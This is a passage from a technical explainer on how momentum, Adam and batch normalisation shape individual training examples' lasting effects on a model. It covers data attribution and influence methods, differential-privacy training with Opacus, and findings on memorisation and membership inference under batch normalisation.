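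An old gradient's share of an ordinary momentum buffer soon becomes negligible. Even with $\beta = 0.99$, only about $10^{-11}$ of the gradient remains after 2,500 steps. The example's effect can last much longer, because its gradient has already changed the weights.

Xu and colleagues measured the lasting effect of a single batch on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. They continued training from one checkpoint in two branches that differed only in the batch used at step 5,000. One branch used a chosen batch that was otherwise kept out of training, and the other used the scheduled batch. With Muon as the optimiser, the loss on the chosen batch was still about 0.030 lower at step 10,000 in the branch that had trained on it. Removing the batch's contribution from Muon's momentum buffer at step 7,500 changed that loss by less than 0.002, so the lasting effect was in the weights.

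Some newer optimisers are designed to retain old gradients. Pagliardini, Ablin and Grangier (2024), in *The AdEMAMix Optimizer*, combined a fast moving average with a much slower one and found that gradients can stay useful for tens of thousands of steps. Xu and colleagues' own optimiser, HyMuon, has a slow buffer in which the chosen batch's gradient still counted two-thirds as much as a new one after 2,500 steps. Removing that gradient from the buffer at step 7,500 raised the loss on the batch at step 10,000 from 3.038 to 3.048. In such optimisers, an example used thousands of steps ago may still contribute to the buffer.

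### What the order of the data does to a fine-tuning run

Sweeney's theorem concerns two runs that start from the same state and use the same batches in different orders. Under plain SGD, the difference between their final weights shrinks with the square of the learning rate. With momentum and a fixed $\beta$, it generally shrinks only in proportion to the learning rate.

Over a short window with a small learning rate, the model's parameters hardly move, so each batch has nearly the same gradient wherever it comes in the order. Plain SGD gives every gradient an impulse weight of 1, so reordering the batches changes the result only through curvature, an effect proportional to the square of the learning rate. Momentum gives gradients different impulse weights depending on their position, so reordering changes the weighted sum even without curvature, unless the differences happen to cancel.

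In the toy run, reversing the order to 4, 2, 1 changes the final weight by 0.057 under plain SGD and by 0.402 with heavy-ball momentum. At a tenth of the learning rate, the change shrinks by a factor of about 95 under plain SGD, to 0.0006, but only by a factor of about 8 with momentum, to 0.050.

To test the theorem, Sweeney saved the complete training state of Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, then trained from that state on the same 16 batches in many orders and at several learning rates. The theorem predicts that the variance across orders is proportional to the fourth power of the learning rate for plain SGD and to the second power for momentum. The measured exponents were 4.00 for SGD, 2.00 for momentum and 1.83 for AdamW. Halving the learning rate therefore makes this variance about 16 times smaller with SGD but about 4 times smaller with momentum.

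A separate control experiment supports the idea that the buffer is the cause. When Sweeney moved $\beta$ closer to 1 as the learning rate fell, so that the buffer averaged over correspondingly more steps, the average difference between two orders again shrank almost in proportion to the square of the learning rate.

The AdamW result is less clear outside the replay. In a wider set of experiments that prepared the model separately at each learning rate, the measured power was 1.20, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.56. Sweeney attributes the lower figure to the different states the models had reached, and correcting for this raises it to 1.86. The powers for plain SGD and for momentum with the adjusted $\beta$ stayed close to 4.

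Sweeney also tested whether the order of training examples could change a practical decision, the choice between two mixtures of fine-tuning data for Llama-3.2-1B. One mixture had equal parts mathematics and code, and the other was split 70 to 30. Sweeney ran 512 AdamW steps 25 times on each mixture, with a different shuffle for each run, and measured the loss on the same held-out text. Pairing every run on one mixture with every run on the other gives 625 comparisons. The table shows how often the mixture with the higher average loss over all its runs had the lower loss in a single comparison.

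| Learning rate | Average gap in loss | Standard deviation across shuffles | Pairs with the opposite sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.00159 | 0.00111 | 16.5% |
| 0.0001 | 0.00083 | 0.00168 | 33.0% |
| 0.0002 | −0.00127 | 0.00422 | 43.7% |

At the highest learning rate, a comparison based on one shuffle per mixture was little better than chance. According to Sweeney's formula, reliably detecting a gap takes about 8 shuffles per mixture at the lowest learning rate and more than 170 at the highest.

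These percentages should not be taken as typical, because Sweeney chose two mixtures that perform almost equally well, and a larger gap would rarely change sign. The 625 pairs also reuse the same 50 runs, so they are not independent. The test does not isolate momentum either, because every run used AdamW and none ran without a momentum buffer. It shows how much the order of the data matters in this kind of fine-tuning. The evidence that the buffer causes part of this effect comes from the Pythia replay.

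The theorem applies to a short window and a small learning rate. As the window lengthens, the curvature terms grow faster than the momentum terms, and the approximation eventually fails. Sweeney expects the differences from separate windows to partly average out when the data is freshly shuffled, but a systematic order, such as easy examples before hard ones, could make them accumulate. All the language-model experiments were on models of modest size and used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. They are the work of a single author, although Sevetlidis and Pavlidis's image experiments independently support the role of the buffer.

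Adam's second moment can matter more than its first. In *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation* (2026), swapping the second moments of two runs reversed which run responded more strongly to ten further updates, while swapping the first moments barely changed their responses.

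## Why do individual contributions stop adding up under Adam?

If the gradients are fixed in advance, the total movement under momentum alone is a sum of separate contributions, one from each gradient. Under Adam, the contributions don't add up this way even for fixed gradients, because Adam divides the averaged gradient by a number that also depends on the gradients. Each example therefore changes how far the other examples move the weights.

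### The update rule

Adam updates its averages of the gradients ($m$, the first moment) and of their squares ($u$, the second moment) as follows:

$$m_{t+1} = \beta_1 m_t + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad u_{t+1} = \beta_2 u_t + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2.$$

Bias correction, which makes up for both averages starting at zero, divides each by the total weight it has given to gradients so far. Counting steps from $t=0$,

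$$\hat m_{t+1} = \frac{m_{t+1}}{1-\beta_1^{t+1}}, \qquad \hat u_{t+1} = \frac{u_{t+1}}{1-\beta_2^{t+1}}, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_{t+1}}{\sqrt{\hat u_{t+1}}+\epsilon}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) recommends defaults of 0.9 for $\beta_1$, 0.999 for $\beta_2$ and $10^{-8}$ for $\epsilon$.

Kingma and Ba designed Adam so that the scale of the gradients would not matter. Doubling every gradient doubles both $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat u}$, so the step stays the same. The step's size is usually at most about the learning rate. This makes the learning rate easier to choose, but it also means the step can't be a sum of contributions proportional to each example's gradient, because doubling all the gradients would double that sum.

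### Two examples in one step

Suppose the first minibatch holds two examples, whose gradients for some weight are 1 and 3. The average is 2, so after bias correction $\hat m = 2$ and $\hat u = 4$. The ratio $2/\sqrt{4}$ is 1, so the weight moves by one learning rate.

If we remove either example, the minibatch gradient changes, but the ratio is still 1, so the weight moves just as far. If we remove both, the gradient is zero and the weight does not move. Each example therefore has a leave-one-out effect of zero on a step that the two cause together. The Shapley value gives each example half the step, as it did with the two photographs of the rare bird, even though one gradient is three times as large as the other.

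Gradients with opposite signs produce the reverse error. If two examples have gradients of 3 and −1, the average is 1 and the weight moves down by one learning rate. Without the first example, the weight would move up by one learning rate, so that example's effect is two learning rates, twice the actual step. Removing the second example would leave the step unchanged, so its effect is zero.

These are extreme cases, because at the first step Adam has no history and uses only the sign of the gradient. Later in training, a single minibatch has much less influence on the second moment. Suppose the gradient has been 2 for thousands of steps, and the next minibatch again holds gradients of 1 and 3. Setting the first example's gradient to zero, while still dividing by two to get the average, shrinks the step by 0.0248 learning rates. Doing the same to the second shrinks it by 0.0746, and to both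 by 0.0996. The separate effects add up to 0.0994, which is about 0.2% less than the joint effect.

The discrepancy can still be large over several steps. The table shows the three-step run with a learning rate of 0.1 again, this time with Adam's default settings. Each effect is the change in the final weight when the example's gradient is set to zero but its step still takes place.

| Example | Effect under plain SGD | Effect under Adam |
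|---|---|---|
| $x=1$ | 0.081 | 0.132 |
| $x=2$ | 0.171 | 0.048 |
| $x=4$ | 0.371 | 0.017 |
| Sum of effects | 0.623 | 0.197 |
| Final weight | 0.661 | 0.290 |

Under Adam, the individual effects add up to only 68% of the final weight, compared with 94% under plain SGD. The example with the largest gradient now has the smallest effect. In the third step, its gradient raises $|\hat m|$ from 0.93 to 2.33 but also raises $\sqrt{\hat u}$ from 1.24 to 2.52, so their ratio rises only from 0.75 to 0.93.

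Each leave-one-out effect in the table is well defined and takes only one extra run to calculate. But under Adam there is no longer a natural way to divide the final weight between the examples, so any set of shares that adds up depends on a convention.

### How long a large gradient matters

A gradient's contribution to a moment halves after about 7 steps if the decay rate is 0.9, 14 steps if it is 0.95 and 690 steps if it is 0.999. With the default settings, the second moment retains an example's squared gradient about a hundred times as long as the first moment retains the gradient itself. Throughout that time, a large gradient makes the steps smaller for every later example that affects the same parameter.

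For example, if a weight's minibatch gradient is always 1, Adam moves the weight by one learning rate per step. Suppose an unusual example then raises the gradient to 100 in one minibatch. The next 14 or so steps are longer than normal, because the large gradient is still in the first moment. After that, the steps are shorter than normal. They are about a third of the learning rate after 50 steps and still only 41% of it after 690.

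The extra gradient directly moves the weight by about 30 learning rates in total, but it also enlarges the second moment, which reduces the movement from all the later gradients by about 1,540 learning rates. In a real run, the gradients would respond to the shorter steps and recover some of the lost movement. The calculation still shows that an example's main effect can be on how much the model learns from other examples.

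Weights that rarely receive a gradient, such as those for an uncommon word, show the same dependence at ordinary gradient sizes. If the gradient has been zero for thousands of steps, the next example to use the word moves the weight by 3.2 times the learning rate in its own step, however small its gradient. A second example with the same gradient 690 steps later moves the weight by 2.6 times the learning rate, but would have moved it by 3.2 times without the first example.

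Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SPAM*, found that very large gradients, or spikes, are common in language-model training. In models with 60 million to a billion weights, spikes reached up to 1,000 times the typical gradient size. In a simulation with Adam, one spike distorted the first moment for about 50 steps, and the second moment was still distorted when the simulation ended, 170 steps after the spike. When they set the spiked gradients to zero while training a model with 60 million weights, the final model predicted text better. This shows that the spikes did harm, but not how much of the harm came through the second moment, because zeroing a gradient removes it from both moments.

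Shortening the second moment's memory can cause a different problem, an oversized step after a gradient spike. *Adaptive Optimization via Momentum on Variance-Normalized Gradients* (2026) shows that this happens if the denominator recovers from the spike before the first moment does, because part of the spike is still in the first moment. Its proposed optimiser normalises each gradient before adding it to the momentum buffer, which limits how much a single spike can contribute.

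Clipping the minibatch gradient by its norm (its length as a vector) couples examples in a similar way, because one example's large gradient can make the optimiser scale down the whole minibatch. Clipping each example's gradient separately before combining them avoids this. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) also defines this alternative.

### Weights and moments as one state

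Under plain SGD, removing an example from a step is the same as shifting the weights by its logged update. Deng and colleagues point out that this is not true under AdamW, because the second moment depends on the squared gradient. To follow an example's effect, one has to change the gradient itself and track how that changes the weights and both moments.

Liu and Li do this by treating the three as one combined state. Their paired runs differ only in the gradient at one step $s$, by an amount $\xi$. Immediately afterwards, the moments differ by

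$$\delta m_{s+1} = (1-\beta_1)\,\xi, \qquad \delta u_{s+1} = (1-\beta_2)\,(2 g_s\,\xi + \xi^2).$$

The first difference is proportional to $\xi$, so the contributions of several examples add up, but the second has a squared term, so its contributions do not. If the gradient is 2, an example that raises it by 1 raises its square by 5. Two such examples together raise the square by 12, 2 more than the sum of their separate effects.

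The weights also differ by a small amount after step $s$. From then on, an approximate linear rule carries all three differences forward:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\delta w_{t+1}\\ \delta m_{t+1}\\ \delta u_{t+1}\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} D_t+\Gamma_t H_t & \beta_1 M_t & \beta_2 V_t\\ (1-\beta_1)H_t & \beta_1 I & 0\\ 2(1-\beta_2)\,G_t H_t & 0 & \beta_2 I\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\delta w_t\\ \delta m_t\\ \delta u_t\end{pmatrix}.$$

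$H_t$ is the Hessian of the minibatch loss and $G_t$ is a diagonal matrix of the current gradient. $M_t$, $V_t$ and $\Gamma_t$ describe how the weight update responds to a small change in the first moment, the second moment and the current gradient. $D_t$ is the identity matrix, reduced slightly if the optimiser uses weight decay.

The top row shows how differences in the moments become differences in the weights. The entries of $V_t$ have the same sign as the current first moment, so a larger second moment makes the weight's step smaller, whichever direction it is in. Whether this part of an example's effect raises or lowers the weight therefore depends on the other examples' gradients. The lower two rows show how differences in the weights feed back through the Hessian, now into both moments.

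To find the effect on a loss after $h$ steps, Liu and Li multiply the matrices for the intervening steps and take the dot product of the resulting weight difference with the gradient of the loss. A difference in the moments affects the loss only after it has changed the weights.

This explains why a minibatch's effect can be delayed, and the effect can also grow for a while. Liu and Li show this growth with a single weight and a constant matrix, starting with a difference in only one of the moments. If the next step creates a weight difference of $b$, the following step changes it to $b(a+\beta)$, where $a$ is the top-left entry of the matrix and $\beta$ is that moment's decay rate. With $a = 0.99$ and $\beta = 0.9$, the difference almost doubles, even if it eventually fades to zero.

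Where the curvature is positive, the effect can also change sign, for the same reason as with heavy-ball momentum. Feedback through the second moment can strengthen or weaken this, depending on the signs of the first moment, the gradient and the curvature.

### Testing the combined state

Liu and Li first tested the approximation on 32 artificial problems with quadratic losses and 512 weights each. They constructed gradient changes that all had the same immediate effect on the loss, to within about one part in a trillion. Over the next 32 steps, each change's largest effect was typically six times its immediate effect, and it differed between changes. Predictions from the combined state ranked the changes almost perfectly by their largest effect, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The size of the gradient change did not predict this ranking, with a correlation of −0.06.

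A difference introduced only into the weights had its largest effect after about 6 steps, one introduced only into the first moment after about 16, and one introduced only into the second moment after about 26.

In the small image classifiers described earlier, Liu and Li also measured how much of the total effect over 12 steps each part of the state could produce alone.

| Part of the state that differs | Convolutional network | Fully connected network |
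|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 22% | 25% |
| First moment only | 82% | 83% |
| Second moment only | 3% | 1.5% |
| Weights and first moment | 102.5% | 101% |
| All three | 100% | 100% |

The first moment accounts for most of the effect, and including the second moment makes the total slightly smaller. But the table covers only 12 steps, and the second moment has a half-life of 690 steps, so the table is weak evidence about the second moment's long-term effect. The effects also varied in sign. Of the 96 largest that Liu and Li examined, 57 raised the loss and 39 lowered it.

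The effects depended little on which minibatches came next. When Liu and Li repeated the experiment with 32 different sets of later minibatches, the ranking of the gradient changes in a single repetition typically correlated at 0.96 with the average ranking in the fully connected network and 0.87 in the convolutional one. This was true even for gradient changes with identical immediate effects. An estimate that used only information available at the time of the change correlated at 0.94 and 0.76 with the average ranking. The same kind of estimate had no predictive value in the artificial problems, so it may not work elsewhere.

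The evidence from language models is weaker. Liu and Li tested eight gradient changes in each of nine set-ups, which combined Pythia models of three sizes with three text collections. Over eight steps, the predictions had the right sign for 65 of the 72 largest effects. But they ranked the changes no better than the immediate effect did. Both had a median rank correlation of 0.76.

One language-model result shows how closely Adam's two moments depend on each other. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, introducing only the first moment's difference changed the loss by as much as 50 in the smallest model, while introducing the differences in both moments changed it by about 0.01. This is probably because a large gradient normally also enlarges the denominator of its update, and the step becomes enormous when that denominator stays small. AdamW would never reach this mismatched state by itself,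 so the result does not measure a minibatch's effect in ordinary training.

The linear approximation is also more accurate for small changes. In the image classifiers and language models, the typical error was about 4% of the effect when Liu and Li scaled the gradient change down to a sixteenth of its size. At full size, the error was 39% in the convolutional network and the language models, and 63% in the fully connected network. These changes came from replacing whole minibatches. Removing one example from a large minibatch would usually change the gradient less, so the approximation should be more accurate.

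### Making the shares add up again

Dividing credit between examples requires shares that add up, which the combined state does not provide. The step-by-step Shapley method of Wang, Mittal and colleagues provides such shares, but its formula assumes plain SGD. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that SGD-based scores have a correlation of only about 0.11 with examples' true contributions under Adam, and proposes a version of the method for Adam.

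The figure of 0.11 probably overstates the error from using the wrong formula. In the experiments section, Ding and colleagues say the corresponding comparison is between scores from two separate training runs, one with SGD and one with Adam. Those runs reach different weights, so their scores could differ even if each formula were right for its own run. In a single Adam run, the SGD formula's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the examples' actual one-step effects, although the paper's introduction gives this correlation as 0.74.

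Ding and colleagues also estimated Shapley values by retraining on subsets of the data, which avoids both formulas. The values under SGD and Adam had a correlation of 0.06. This suggests that an example's value depends heavily on the optimiser, but sampling noise in the estimates would also lower the correlation. Comparing two sets of estimates for the same optimiser would show how much of an effect the noise has.

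To restore additivity, their method treats the optimiser state at the start of each step as fixed. It replaces the denominator with $A_t = \sqrt{\hat u_t}+\epsilon$, which contains only past gradients, and drops the terms in which the current gradient is squared or cubed. With $g_z$ for example $z$'s part of the minibatch gradient, the remaining update is

$$-\eta_t\,\frac{\beta_1 m_t}{(1-\beta_1^{t+1})\,A_t} \;-\; \eta_t\,\frac{1-\beta_1}{(1-\beta_1^{t+1})\,A_t}\sum_z g_z.$$

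The first term comes from past gradients and is the same whichever examples are in the minibatch. The second is a sum with one term per example. The dot product of an example's term with the gradient of a test loss gives the part of its score that distinguishes it from the rest of the minibatch.

In the earlier case where the gradient had long been 2, this assumption gives the two examples shares of 0.025 and 0.075 learning rates, very close to their actual effects of 0.0248 and 0.0746. It is much less accurate for an example that changes the denominator substantially. When the unusual example raises the gradient from 1 to 100, the formula gives an increase in step length of 9.9 learning rates, but the actual increase is 2.3.

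The assumption also leaves out most of an example's effect after its own step. With $\beta_1$ at 0.9, 90% of a gradient is applied in later steps through the history term, which the method does not trace back to the examples that produced it. The method also omits an example's effect on later denominators, which in the same illustration reduced the movement from other gradients by 1,540 times the learning rate. Like the SGD version, it ignores how the example changes later gradients by changing the weights.

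Ding and colleagues report a correlation above 0.99 between their scores and the true contributions, which they define as the effect of a single Adam step from the current state. This shows that the formula is accurate for that step, but not that the scores predict what would happen if the example were absent from training. The faster version of the method, which uses the sum above, had a correlation of 0.98 with the fuller formula, but only 0.75 during the first ten steps, when each new gradient has the most influence on the second moment.

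The scores can still be useful. Ding and colleagues used them to search about 1,000 training texts for the original of a heavily paraphrased sentence. On average, the original ranked 97th with the Adam-based scores and 193rd with the SGD-based scores. They also used the scores to remove the least valuable 10% of 5,000 film-review sentences. A classifier retrained on the rest reached 88.8% accuracy, against 87.0% after removing a random 10%. With 20% removed, the advantage fell to 0.35 percentage points, or about three of the 872 test sentences. Including the calculation slowed the training of a small GPT-2 model only slightly, to 95% of normal speed.

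*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) restores additivity with a similar convention, splitting each gradient into three components and applying the same adaptive learning rate to all of them. The software library in *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead passes each example's gradient through Adam's formula separately, as if it were the whole minibatch. The results may not add up to the real update. For example, if two examples have gradients of 3 and −1 at the first step, the formula gives each a step of one learning rate, in opposite directions. These cancel out, although the real step is one full learning rate.

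A score can be useful for choosing training data without describing the real update. In *OptiSelect*, Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi (2026) score candidate texts with a fixed optimiser state and an additive model, which they say need not match what the optimiser does. They found that AdamW's scoring rule selected the best data even when they trained the model with a variant of Muon.

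## Why does batch normalisation make an example's gradient depend on its batch?

Batch normalisation affects how a gradient is computed, whereas momentum and Adam affect how it is used afterwards. In a batch-normalised network, the output for one example depends on the other examples in the minibatch, so the example has no gradient that is purely its own.

### The same example in two batches

Take one channel of one layer, and let $h_1, \dots, h_B$ be its activations for the $B$ examples in a minibatch. Batch normalisation computes

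$$\mu = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j} h_j, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j}(h_j-\mu)^2, \qquad \hat h_i = \frac{h_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad y_i = \gamma\,\hat h_i + \beta.$$

The network learns the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ (different from momentum's $\beta$). The small constant $\epsilon$ has the same purpose as in Adam, and the examples below omit it.

Suppose three examples in a batch have activations of 1, 2 and 6. Their mean is 3 and their standard deviation is 2.16, so the normalised values are −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39. Without the third example, the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the first two values become −1 and 1. The second example's value has changed sign although its activation is still 2. Many networks next apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. With a scale of 1 and no shift, ReLU would set the second example's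 value to zero if the third example were in the batch, and leave it at 1 otherwise.

In a convolutional network, batch normalisation computes each channel's mean and variance over every location in every image in the batch. *Revisiting Small Batch Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that 32 images, each with a 10-by-10 grid of activations, would give 3,200 values per channel. Each image still supplies 100 of them.

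Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) pointed out this dependence when they introduced the method in *Batch Normalization*. They accepted it because training became much faster. Their image classifier matched the accuracy of a leading model in a fourteenth of the training steps. A finished model normally avoids the dependence by using running statistics collected during training instead of the current batch's statistics.

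### How one loss reaches the other examples

The dependence also affects the backward pass, in which training works out how each loss responds to each weight. Raising activation $h_i$ slightly raises the mean by $1/B$ of that amount and changes the standard deviation by $\hat h_i/B$ of it. Both changes affect every normalised value in the minibatch. Combining them with the direct effect on $h_i$ itself gives

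$$\frac{\partial \hat h_j}{\partial h_i} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(I_{ij} - \frac{1}{B} - \frac{\hat h_i\,\hat h_j}{B}\right),$$

where $I_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are the same example and 0 otherwise. The second term comes from the shared mean and the third from the shared standard deviation.

In the batch of 1, 2 and 6, suppose the loss on the second example rises by one unit for each unit increase in that example's normalised value. The gradient of this loss is then 0.276 with respect to the second example's own activation, −0.220 with respect to the first's and −0.055 with respect to the third's. Raising the first activation from 1 to 1.01 would lower the second example's loss by about 0.0022.

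Backpropagation carries each of these gradients back to the weights that produced the activation and multiplies it by that example's inputs. The loss on the second example therefore changes the weights partly according to the contents of the first and third examples. The labels of those two examples don't affect this change, because the mean and variance depend only on the activations.

In *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*, Doan, Gu and Alouani (2026) describe the backward pass as a projection. It removes the parts of the gradient that would shift all the activations equally or stretch them away from their mean, since normalisation would undo both changes. An example far from the mean loses much of its own gradient this way. For the activation of 6, the bracket in the formula is only 0.024, because its normalised value, 1.39, is close to 1.41, the maximum possible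 in a batch of three.

A larger minibatch weakens each of these links but creates more of them, so their combined effect may not shrink. With 256 examples, the link between two examples near the mean is about 1/256 as strong as the direct effect, but each example has 255 such links.

### What counts as "this example's gradient"

In plain SGD without batch normalisation, the gradient of the total loss is a sum of one term per example, and each term can be computed from its example alone. With batch normalisation, the gradient is still the sum of the gradients of the individual losses, but computing any of them requires the other examples in the batch. What counts as one example's gradient therefore has to be defined by convention.

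To compare conventions, we can add a fourth example with an activation of 3 to the batch. The mean stays at 3, and the standard deviation falls to 1.87. The first two examples (1 and 2) should have low outputs and the other two (3 and 6) high ones, so the slope of the loss is 1 for each of the first two and −1 for each of the others. Suppose one weight has an input of 1 for the second example and 0 for the rest, like the weight for a pixel that is lit only in the second image. The gradient of the total loss with respect to this weight is 0.305.

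| Activation of the example | Statistics held fixed | Gradient of its loss | Full gradient minus gradient without the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.210 | −0.102 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.363 | 0.305 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.134 | 0.195 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.019 | −0.511 |
| Sum, before rounding | 0.535 | 0.305 | −0.112 |

**Holding the statistics fixed** means treating the mean and standard deviation as constants. The calculation is simple and credits only the second example, but the total is 75% too high. Computing a score from a saved model in prediction mode is similar, except that the constants are running statistics.

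This convention does not describe real training. Ioffe and Szegedy explain why, using the example of a layer that adds a learned constant, the bias, to every activation and then subtracts the mean. If the update ignores the subtraction, the bias keeps growing while the output and the loss stay the same. In their early experiments, models blew up when the gradient calculation ignored the normalisation. *Batch Renormalization* (2017) gives the same reason for not simply normalising by moving averages during training.

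**Differentiating through an example weight** means multiplying one example's loss by an adjustable number and measuring how the batch's gradient changes with that number. This gives the full gradient of that example's loss, including the paths through the other examples' activations. The gradients for all the examples in the batch add up to the batch's total gradient.

However, an example whose loss has a weight of zero still affects the batch's mean and standard deviation. If we ignore the loss on the example with activation 6, the gradient therefore falls only from 0.305 to 0.286. If we remove the example from the batch, the gradient rises to 0.816. The standard deviation of the remaining activations is only 0.82, so the same change in an activation has a larger effect on its normalised value.

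This matters for influence functions, which use the effect of slightly changing an example's weight to estimate the effect of removing it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which the weight multiplies the example's loss. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) applies the idea to a whole training run, working backwards through the run to find how the final model's output depends on the data weights. In a batch-normalised network, setting this weight to zero removes the example's loss but leaves the example in its minibatches, where it still affects the mean and variance. Applying the weight to the mean and variance as well would make a weight of zero equivalent to removal.

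**Recomputing the statistics without the example** gives the change in the batch gradient needed for a leave-one-out comparison at that step. These changes do not sum to the batch gradient, and they can differ greatly from the other measures. The example with activation 6 has no share of the gradient when the statistics are fixed and a small positive share when we differentiate its loss, but including it in the batch lowers the batch gradient by 0.511.

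The unrolled formula for plain SGD began with the example's logged update, $-\frac{\eta_s}{B}\nabla\ell(z,w_s)$. With batch normalisation, the first difference between the actual and counterfactual runs is instead

$$w_{s+1}-w'_{s+1} = -\eta_s\big(G(\mathcal{B}) - G(\mathcal{B}\setminus z)\big),$$

where $G(\mathcal{B})$ is the gradient for the whole minibatch and $G(\mathcal{B}\setminus z)$ is the gradient after removing $z$ and recomputing the statistics. Both still divide the sum of the losses by $B$. Leaving $z$'s place empty is no longer enough to define the counterfactual run, because we must also say which activations the mean and variance include. A run that puts another example in $z$'s place would have different statistics again.

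Once we fix that rule, the leave-one-out effect is well defined. Calculating the first difference for one example takes one more pass over the rest of its minibatch. Doing so for every example is possible, but takes about $B$ times as much computation as the original step.

Some software instead computes per-example gradients by multiplying the gradient that arrives at each example's activation by that example's inputs. In the batch of four, this assigns the whole 0.305 to the second example. These shares also add up to the total, but they mix the examples' losses. The second example's share combines 0.363 from its own loss with −0.057 from the other three.

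*Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017) avoids the problem of examples' gradients depending on each other by treating a whole batch as a single sample. This works well when several machines share a minibatch and each computes its own statistics. If eight machines process 32 images each, an image's normalised values depend on 31 others instead of 255, and the eight groups' gradients add up exactly. Someone reconstructing one image's effect would have to know which images shared its machine. The paper also notes that changing the number of examples used to compute the statistics changes the loss function itself, so a gradient computed in a smaller batch differs from the original by more than noise.

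### Why private training avoids batch normalisation

Research on differential privacy independently confirms the problem. Differential privacy guarantees that changing one record in the training data has only a limited effect on the probability of any result. The usual method, DP-SGD, computes a gradient for every example, shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$, averages the resulting gradients and adds random noise. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) explains that the shortening, called clipping, bounds each example's influence, and that the noise is proportional to $C$ so that it can mask that influence.

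This reasoning requires each gradient to depend on only one record. Replacing a record then changes one term of the average, by at most $2C/B$. With batch normalisation, all $B$ terms can change, and the limit rises to $2C$, as *Projection-Based Federated Learning on Compact Submanifolds with Geometry-Independent Differential Privacy* (2026) points out. For a minibatch of 512, the same privacy guarantee would need 512 times as much noise. These are worst-case limits and do not measure how much one example usually affects the gradients in its batch.

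Computing the gradients one example at a time does not help. *How to DP-fy ML* describes software that does this by treating each example as a batch of one. In a fully connected layer with batch normalisation, each activation then equals its batch mean, so the normalised value is zero whatever the input.

Opacus, Meta's library for differentially private training, therefore checks a model's layers before training starts. Yousefpour, Shilov and colleagues (2021), in *Opacus*, write that a per-sample gradient cannot be defined if layers mix information across a batch. This is slightly too strong, because the gradient of one example's loss within its batch is well defined. But clipping that gradient does not limit the example's influence on other examples' gradients.

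Opacus' own *Guide to module validators and fixers* gives a more careful account, explaining that batch normalisation could in principle have a privacy mechanism of its own, but that the library raises an error and offers a replacement. In Opacus' *Building an Image Classifier with Differential Privacy*, a standard ResNet-18 fails the check until an automatic tool swaps its batch normalisation for group normalisation. The guide says this swap causes no meaningful loss of performance. The tutorial reports 76% accuracy without privacy and 61% with it, but both models use group normalisation, so these results do not test the guide's claim.

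*On the effect of normalization layers on Differentially Private training* (2020) notes that batch normalisation's running statistics are part of the released model, so a private version would have to add noise to them too, which uses up some of the privacy budget. *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) finds that batch normalisation is incompatible with clipping each example's gradient, but can work in schemes that clip the update from a whole small batch instead.

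Most researchers avoid batch normalisation in differentially private training. The review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025) found that group normalisation was the most common choice among studies that reported which normalisation they used, and that some studies used none. *Differentially Private Natural Gradient Descent* (2026) replaced every batch normalisation layer with group normalisation.

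Replacing batch normalisation with layer normalisation can complicate comparisons between private and non-private models. The genomics models in *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) use batch normalisation when trained without differential privacy and layer normalisation when trained with it, so any difference in how well they resist attack could come partly from the change in normalisation.

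PyTorch, the framework that Opacus extends, has a related implementation problem. According to PyTorch's *Patching Batch Norm*, its tool for processing many inputs separately in parallel fails on batch normalisation layers because it cannot update one shared set of running statistics from several inputs at once. The recommended fixes again include group normalisation.

### Normalising within one example

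Layer normalisation computes the mean and variance of a single example's activations. Group normalisation does the same for separate groups of that example's channels, and RMSNorm divides the example's activations by their root mean square without subtracting a mean. If an example's activations are 3 and 4, their root mean square is 3.54, and RMSNorm turns them into 0.85 and 1.13 regardless of the other examples in the minibatch.

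The textbook *Machine Learning* (2025) notes that layer, instance and group normalisation do not normalise across the samples in a batch. Their shared statistics link activations in the backward pass only within the same example, so the batch gradient is again a sum of terms, one per example, that we can compute separately. Earlier examples still affect each term through the weights, as they do under plain SGD.

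### Does batch normalisation make models memorise more?

Doan and colleagues tested whether batch normalisation makes a model depend more on unusual training examples. They trained five convolutional architectures with and without batch normalisation on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and gave some images random wrong labels. No general pattern connects these images to their labels, so a model can predict the labels only by memorising them. They trained for 200 epochs using Adam with minibatches of 256, and ran each experiment five times.

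In every main comparison by Doan and colleagues, models with batch normalisation fitted more of the wrong labels. At a learning rate ten times higher, they did so in 18 of 20 cases. The difference remained when the models were compared after the same number of steps, or at similar test loss or accuracy, so faster training does not fully explain it. In another experiment, Doan and colleagues added images from a different dataset to CIFAR-10, and models without batch normalisation were about 3% less accurate on the added images.

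The models were also easier to attack. Doan and colleagues used a strong membership inference attack that trains 32 similar models to learn how a model's outputs change when an example is in its training data. They measured the attack's success by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training example above a random example the model wasn't trained on.

| Training data | Increase in attack AUC with batch normalisation |
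|---|---|
| Clean CIFAR-10 | At least 1% |
| CIFAR-10 with 1% unusual images | At least 3% on average |
| CIFAR-10 with 5% unusual images | At least 4% on average |
| CIFAR-10 with wrong labels | About 5% |

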